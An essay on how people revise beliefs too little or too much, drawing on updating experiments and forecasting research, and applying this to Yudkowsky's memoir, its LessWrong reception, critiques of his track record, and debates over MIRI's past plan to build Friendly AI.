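Early laboratory research suggested that people revise their beliefs too little. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and others ran experiments in which people judged which of two bags some poker chips came from. Suppose that 70% of the chips are red in one bag and 30% in the other, and that someone draws eight red chips and four blue ones, putting each chip back before drawing the next. The mostly red bag is then about 30 times likelier than the other, or 97% likely. According to Atanasov and colleagues, Edwards held that people update in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism.

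Later work suggests that people move too little only when the evidence is fairly strong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Each person started at 50%, and the correct credence after a signal ranged from just over 50% upwards. People moved too little when the correct credence was 67% or more and too far when it was below 60%, with the switch at about 64%. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong. A survey of more than 500 earlier experimental treatments found none that used a signal weaker than 60%, which would explain why researchers had mostly found people moving too little.

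Augenblick and colleagues fit their results with a formula in which the perceived strength of a signal is 0.88 times its true strength raised to the power 0.76. Strength is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. Evidence that is 36 times more likely if a plan is unsafe than if it is safe therefore has a strength of about 3.6. By the formula, people would treat it as only about ten times more likely. Someone 90% confident that the plan is safe would drop to 47%, when the evidence warrants a drop to 20%. The 47% is only a rough guide, because it applies the formula to a different task with a different starting credence.

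By the same formula, if the evidence arrived as ten equal weak signals and people simply added up their impressions, they would finish at about 14%, below the correct 20%. That counts against the idea that evidence arriving in small doses always protects an old belief. But people in the experiments also gave too little weight to the number of signals they had seen, which would keep them closer to their old belief. They also had no career or public argument at stake, so the experiments don't measure the pressure to repair a plan, which Yudkowsky thinks slowed him down.

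Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know the correct credence. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) found a test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing it. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence.

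Their example is a person who will see two fair coins tossed in turn and wants to know if both will land heads. The person's credence starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to zero, and the movement (the sum of the squared changes in credence) is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. Someone whose movement is regularly larger than their initial uncertainty is changing their mind more than what they learn justifies.

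In the 2019 working version of the paper, they apply the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average the forecasters moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Augenblick and colleagues also studied over 5 million sports bets and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an American stock index. The credences implied by the prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was not very informative, and too little when the outcome was close.

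The test is poor at detecting a single rearguard action. A fall from 90% to 20% counts as 0.49 of movement if it happens at once, but only 0.07 if it happens in seven equal steps. Augenblick and Rabin show that one series of very small movements can never reject the hypothesis that a person is rational. Rejecting it would take many such series, or a record of the evidence.

Atanasov and colleagues studied over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from the tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent small changes. The least skilled tended to confirm their first judgement, or to change it rarely and by a lot. The researchers measured separately how often people changed a forecast, how often they re-entered the old number and how far they moved it on average. For example, a forecaster who went from 25% to 45% and then to 9% had an average change of 28 points.

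The small-step forecasters did better because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their advantage doesn't show that large admissions of error are a mistake. The people who improved most after their first forecast were those who updated often. Yudkowsky's first position in 1997 was badly wrong, and taking small steps like someone who started near the truth would have kept him wrong for longer. The tournament's questions also had answers that everyone could check, and forecasters could see their scores.

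There is some evidence that smaller steps themselves improve accuracy, rather than just following from a good first forecast. The researchers gave an hour of training to about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, and report in Scientific American that the trained group then updated more often, in smaller steps, and was more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that the change in step size accounts for part of the gain. For ordinary news about ordinary questions, then, most people probably do better with small, frequent changes. But these results provide little evidence about how someone should respond after just finding out that the main reason for a plan was false.

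Researchers now run similar tests on AI systems. *Martingale Score* (He and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a language model's current credence predicts its next change. A rational reasoner's credence shouldn't predict this at all. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this score and Augenblick and Rabin's test to AI agents. A better test for a rearguard action would be whether each change predicts another in the same direction, as it does for someone who reports 80%, then 70%, then 60%.

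### Saying "oops" too early

Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post on saying "oops" worried about false alarms. One pointed out that the first small sign of a mistake may mean nothing, and that jumping to the conclusion that you were wrong could do as much harm as clinging to the belief that you were right. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had ever seen a person recognize a large mistake too early.

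The comments under *The Importance of Saying “Oops”* contain some decent answers. One reader says the mistake happens all the time when people don't want to do something and are looking for reasons to stop. Another says they went back and forth on at least three things and would have done better with a higher threshold for changing course. A third describes someone who ends every relationship that seems unlikely to last, and so never learns how to make one last. A fourth suggests that the examples people remember are biased, because those who admit a big mistake early don't make the news.

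One reader's story shows how hard it can be to know when to change one's mind. He disliked the courses in his college major in his second year, but others told him that everyone hated those courses and that the advanced ones were better. They weren't, and by the time he was fairly sure of this, he had too many credits to switch easily. He took six years to graduate and still didn't know when he should have realized. Another commenter suggested that he could have asked third-year students whether they had hated the early courses as much as he did, which would have been an easy way to get stronger evidence before deciding.

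The objection is serious, and the finding that people overreact to weak signals supports it. Someone who took Yudkowsky's advice as a reason to make large changes in general would often abandon good plans over weak evidence. But the objection applies more to admitting a mistake than to stopping. A person who is 90% sure that a plan is safe, and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if it isn't, should now be 82% sure that it is safe. It would be wrong for them to announce that the plan was a mistake, but they should still stop if a disaster would be nine times as bad as success would be good.

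Stopping in such cases can be the right policy even though most of the alarms will be false. It is a bad policy when stopping does a lot of harm or when the possible disaster is mild, as it is with most college majors. When a pause does little harm, as Yudkowsky came to think was true of his own project, a person can stop and rethink before knowing whether they have a mistake to admit.

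## How LessWrong has used the post, and how it was turned on its author

LessWrong readers know Yudkowsky's warning about small concessions mainly from *The Importance of Saying “Oops”*, the 2007 post that told his story without saying what the mistake was. Fewer seem to have read the memoir, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. It has 58 points from readers' votes, whereas *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published six days later, has 125 points and 130 comments. One of the few people who commented on the memoir in 2008 summed up its idea by comparing the younger Yudkowsky to someone who learns that the store has no chocolate but, already in the car, drives there anyway to check the baked goods.

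A group of readers revisited the post in September 2012 while working through Yudkowsky's old posts in order. *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* drew three comments, none of which discussed slow changes of mind. One complained that the comments weren't showing up, and the other two were about why Yudkowsky had said that his reasons for studying AI morality didn't matter. In April 2016 a reading group covered the whole Coming of Age sequence, and its announcement got nine points.

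"Oops" has had much more use. GreaterWrong lists 108 posts and comments that link to it, the earliest from August 2007 and the latest an announcement for a reading group in August 2026. The list counts a few essays twice because they were posted on two sites. *My Naturalistic Awakening*, which follows the memoir and opens by summing up the rearguard pattern, has 13 links. LessWrong's guide for new users links to "Oops", which probably contributes to its wider use.

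People often link to "Oops" after something has gone badly wrong. The highest-scoring item on the list is a reflection from February 2023 on Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed three months earlier. Five links come from discussions of Amanda Knox, the American student whom an Italian court convicted of murder and an appeal court freed in 2011. One reader used the title of a 2011 post to ask where they most obviously still needed to say "oops".

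Two other posts on the list develop the idea, and both link to "Oops". "Cached Selves" (2009) is about how people come to believe things because they have already said them or acted on them. This is close to a motive Yudkowsky names in the memoir, the wish to defend a position one has argued for in public, but "Cached Selves" adds that the wish to be consistent can create a belief as well as preserve one. "So You've Changed Your Mind" (2011) is about what comes after a person gives up a belief that mattered to them, which was Yudkowsky's situation in 2001.

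"Oops" leaves out the memoir's points about lines of retreat and about doubts that grow while the plan stays the same. Someone who knows only the shorter post could honestly change their mind and feel that they had followed its advice, but never check which of their plans depended on the old belief.

### The early mistakes as a track record

Yudkowsky also gave readers a reason to doubt his current views by publishing his mistakes. In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader called Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac found it odd that someone so open about failure still wrote as if he had never admitted one.

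Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made a fuller version of this criticism in his June 2022 post "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, and GreaterWrong lists it among the posts that link to *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Garfinkel wrote it because Yudkowsky's recent essay "Death with Dignity" had persuaded people that they were almost certain to die soon, although it contained few new arguments. He concluded that they were relying on Yudkowsky's authority, and he wanted newcomers to know about the weaker parts of Yudkowsky's record.

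Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments. But he pointed to a series of dramatic predictions Yudkowsky had made, beginning with his early belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone soon. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had been overconfident at each stage of his career and hadn't obviously learned from it, and that people should therefore give his estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers.

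This is a different charge from fighting a rearguard action, but both could be true. In 2002 Yudkowsky gave up his belief about what a superintelligence would do. If Garfinkel is right, he kept the habit of confidently predicting disaster, and no concession about AI's morality would have corrected that. But he did stop fighting the rearguard action, and someone assessing his record should count that too.

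Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. Others might have cleaner records only because they had made no large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still take his general outlook seriously. As an illustration, suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and everyone else gives them 10%. Someone who halves his figure to 45%, and gives it 30% of the weight, arrives at

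0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 20.5%.

This is only about twice what they would have believed without him, and Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that the exact figure can matter enormously. Preventing a pandemic does little long-term good if AI is about to kill everyone. Someone who thinks there is a 99.99% chance of that should give the prevention a one in 10,000 chance of mattering in the long run, while someone who puts the chance at 50% should give it one in two. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%. Moving from 99.99% to 95% makes work on pandemics 500 times more valuable, so the number of percentage points by which someone changes their mind is a poor guide to how much their plans should change.

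Garfinkel later published a list of corrections. He said he hadn't supported his main conclusion well enough, and should either have defended it or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also said he should have explained that he picked the first examples that came to mind, because this affects how far readers can generalize from them. He would have clarified his comments on how quickly AI might overtake people, and perhaps dropped an example about whether advanced AIs must have consistent goals.

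Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, but Garfinkel pointed out that few young people found an organization and spend years working because of such a forecast. He conceded that one might be able to compile a similar list for any public intellectual. Without such lists for other people, Garfinkel's examples show that Yudkowsky has been badly overconfident, but not that he is worse than the researchers Garfinkel would rank with him.

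One commenter worried that people would stop taking risks on speculative ideas if everyone dismissed them for a past mistake. Similarly, if readers treat a frank memoir mainly as evidence against its author, other writers have a reason to admit as little as possible. Garfinkel is right that people need to know an adviser's record, but they should give some credit to advisers who help supply it.

### How far back did he go?

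In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Dynamically_Linked asked how many of his earlier decisions Yudkowsky reconsidered once he realized that building a Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. In particular, the commenter asked whether Yudkowsky had reconsidered if AI was still the best route.

The commenter quoted a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, but wasn't sure whether it came before or after the realization. In it Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, which had ranked above AI among his practical priorities in 1996. He thought it would need at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal obstacles. Nobody was offering the money, and computers kept getting faster. So he had at least considered the alternative, but he was still appealing to a deadline, now set by faster computers instead of nanotechnological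 war.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had used the deadline as a reason to hurry, but by 2008 he had stopped. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, told him in the same discussion that anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably not be the first to build a powerful AI. Yudkowsky answered that solving Friendliness and building a powerful AI were one problem, and that nobody could see what it required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time pressure. He still meant to build the AI. In a video that went online in 2011, he described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one, and added, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

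Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argues that this remaining part of the plan was also a mistake. Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had been telling Yudkowsky so since 2004. He asks the same question as the 2008 commenter, though he doesn't base his case on the memoir. He expects defenders to say that the plan was worth trying because nobody could have known how hard the technical problem would be. He answers that the plan would have been bad even if the problem had turned out to be easy.

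Dai's best argument is that a small team would fail to notice some problems, so even if its design were safe, the team could not have been confident enough of this to justify switching it on. The project was therefore pointless if its members were careful enough never to use what they built, and reckless if they would have used it anyway. Dai adds that success would have given a few people enormous power without everyone else's consent, and that the plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

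Dai also objects that MIRI was relying on its own moral philosophy. Yudkowsky had replaced his 1997 metaethics with a new one by 2008, but the plan still depended on his getting metaethics right. Dai recalls asking who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. A reader replied that anyone who wants the truth must sometimes reject what most people believe, and that academic philosophy may be in too poor a state to defer to. The reader also admitted that it is much easier to be sure that others are wrong than that you are right. Yudkowsky's history supports that caution, since he was confident of his first metaethics for years.

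Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the plan in a comment that he described as three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He thinks Dai conflates the decision to build an AI with the decision to warn people about AI. The warnings may have drawn others into the race, but Byrnes doubts that anyone founded a company because they expected MIRI to succeed. He also thinks that any project to build a superintelligence, including a large international one, would share most of the faults on Dai's list. As he understood it, MIRI's case was always that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. To answer that, a critic has to offer a better plan, not just list the faults of MIRI's.

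Dai accepted the point and restated his alternative, which was to create more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection and delay AI until they grew up. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe, so having more of them might only bring the same outcome sooner. It's hard to say who is right, but the exchange shows a weakness in Yudkowsky's account of his recovery. He explains in detail how he discovered that his plan was deadly, but says much less about how the new plan compared with the other options.

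Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, at first questioned whether MIRI had ever had such a plan. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about ten years, and remembered them trying to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. He objected to the phrase "take over the world", and Dai changed the post to say "world-altering". After rereading the old discussions, Habryka agreed that the debate had been real and that enhancing human intelligence now looked like a much better bet. But he didn't think Yudkowsky deserved much blame. In a paper from the same period as the memoir, Yudkowsky had written that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than human enhancement, and that he might "switch jobs" if somebody found a better method.

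That is a good answer to the 2008 question about credences, but a less satisfying one about plans. Yudkowsky was openly unsure which route was better, yet his institute pursued one of them for years. A small organization can't do everything, and a person can reasonably work on one option while hoping that others take up the rest. But one participant in the discussion recalled people telling him they saw no need to work on human enhancement because MIRI was presumably already doing it.

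### MIRI's account of its own history

MIRI briefly tells the story in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, where it says that around 2003 it turned from trying to speed up AI to trying to make it safe. This matches Yudkowsky's dates for his change of plan, but it leaves out the years when he had accepted the danger and was still in a hurry to build AI.

The institute's later changes also look like a series of small retreats. Its founding mission in 2000 was to create a Friendly AI. Under its 2013 bylaws, it would build one only "as necessary". By 2017 it hoped somebody would build a much more limited AI, just powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger. In 2020 it reported that its main line of research had largely failed. Since 2023 it has put most of its effort into persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

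Habryka sees this as a success for Yudkowsky's method. About 14 years earlier, the researcher Carl Shulman had argued that the point of a small team was that it could abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. He used Yudkowsky's phrase for this, "halt, melt, and catch fire". Habryka thinks MIRI did this when its confidential research failed.

The record partly supports him. The 2020 step followed three years of disappointing work, so MIRI was responding to evidence it hadn't had before. However, the research could only show that the technical problem was hard. Dai's objections about power, consent and unnoticed errors didn't depend on the research results, and people could have weighed them in 2004. MIRI has said that the plan to switch on such an AI without the world's agreement wouldn't work, but another LessWrong commenter noted that, as far as they knew, it had never said it was wrong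 to make such a plan. If Dai is right, this is another case of conceding only what the latest setback requires.

Yudkowsky's present answer to the 2008 question is at least clear. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, says it makes no difference whether well-meaning people win the race to superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control what they would build. He now rejects both the hurry of 2001 and the idea that "someone" should be MIRI.

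Critics now accuse him of being too slow to move in the other direction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that evidence can't refute predictions of catastrophe like his. They have an interest in the matter, since they published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and open it by saying that critics accuse them of doing work that endangers the world. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Yudkowsky had long ago answered people who accept only one kind of evidence, in this case empirical evidence.

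The reader has a point, because Yudkowsky's most important change of mind, in 2002, came from an argument rather than an experiment. But he took six years to find that argument, with no experiment to correct him in the meantime. That gives him a reason to say in advance which results from present-day AI would make him less worried, and by how much.
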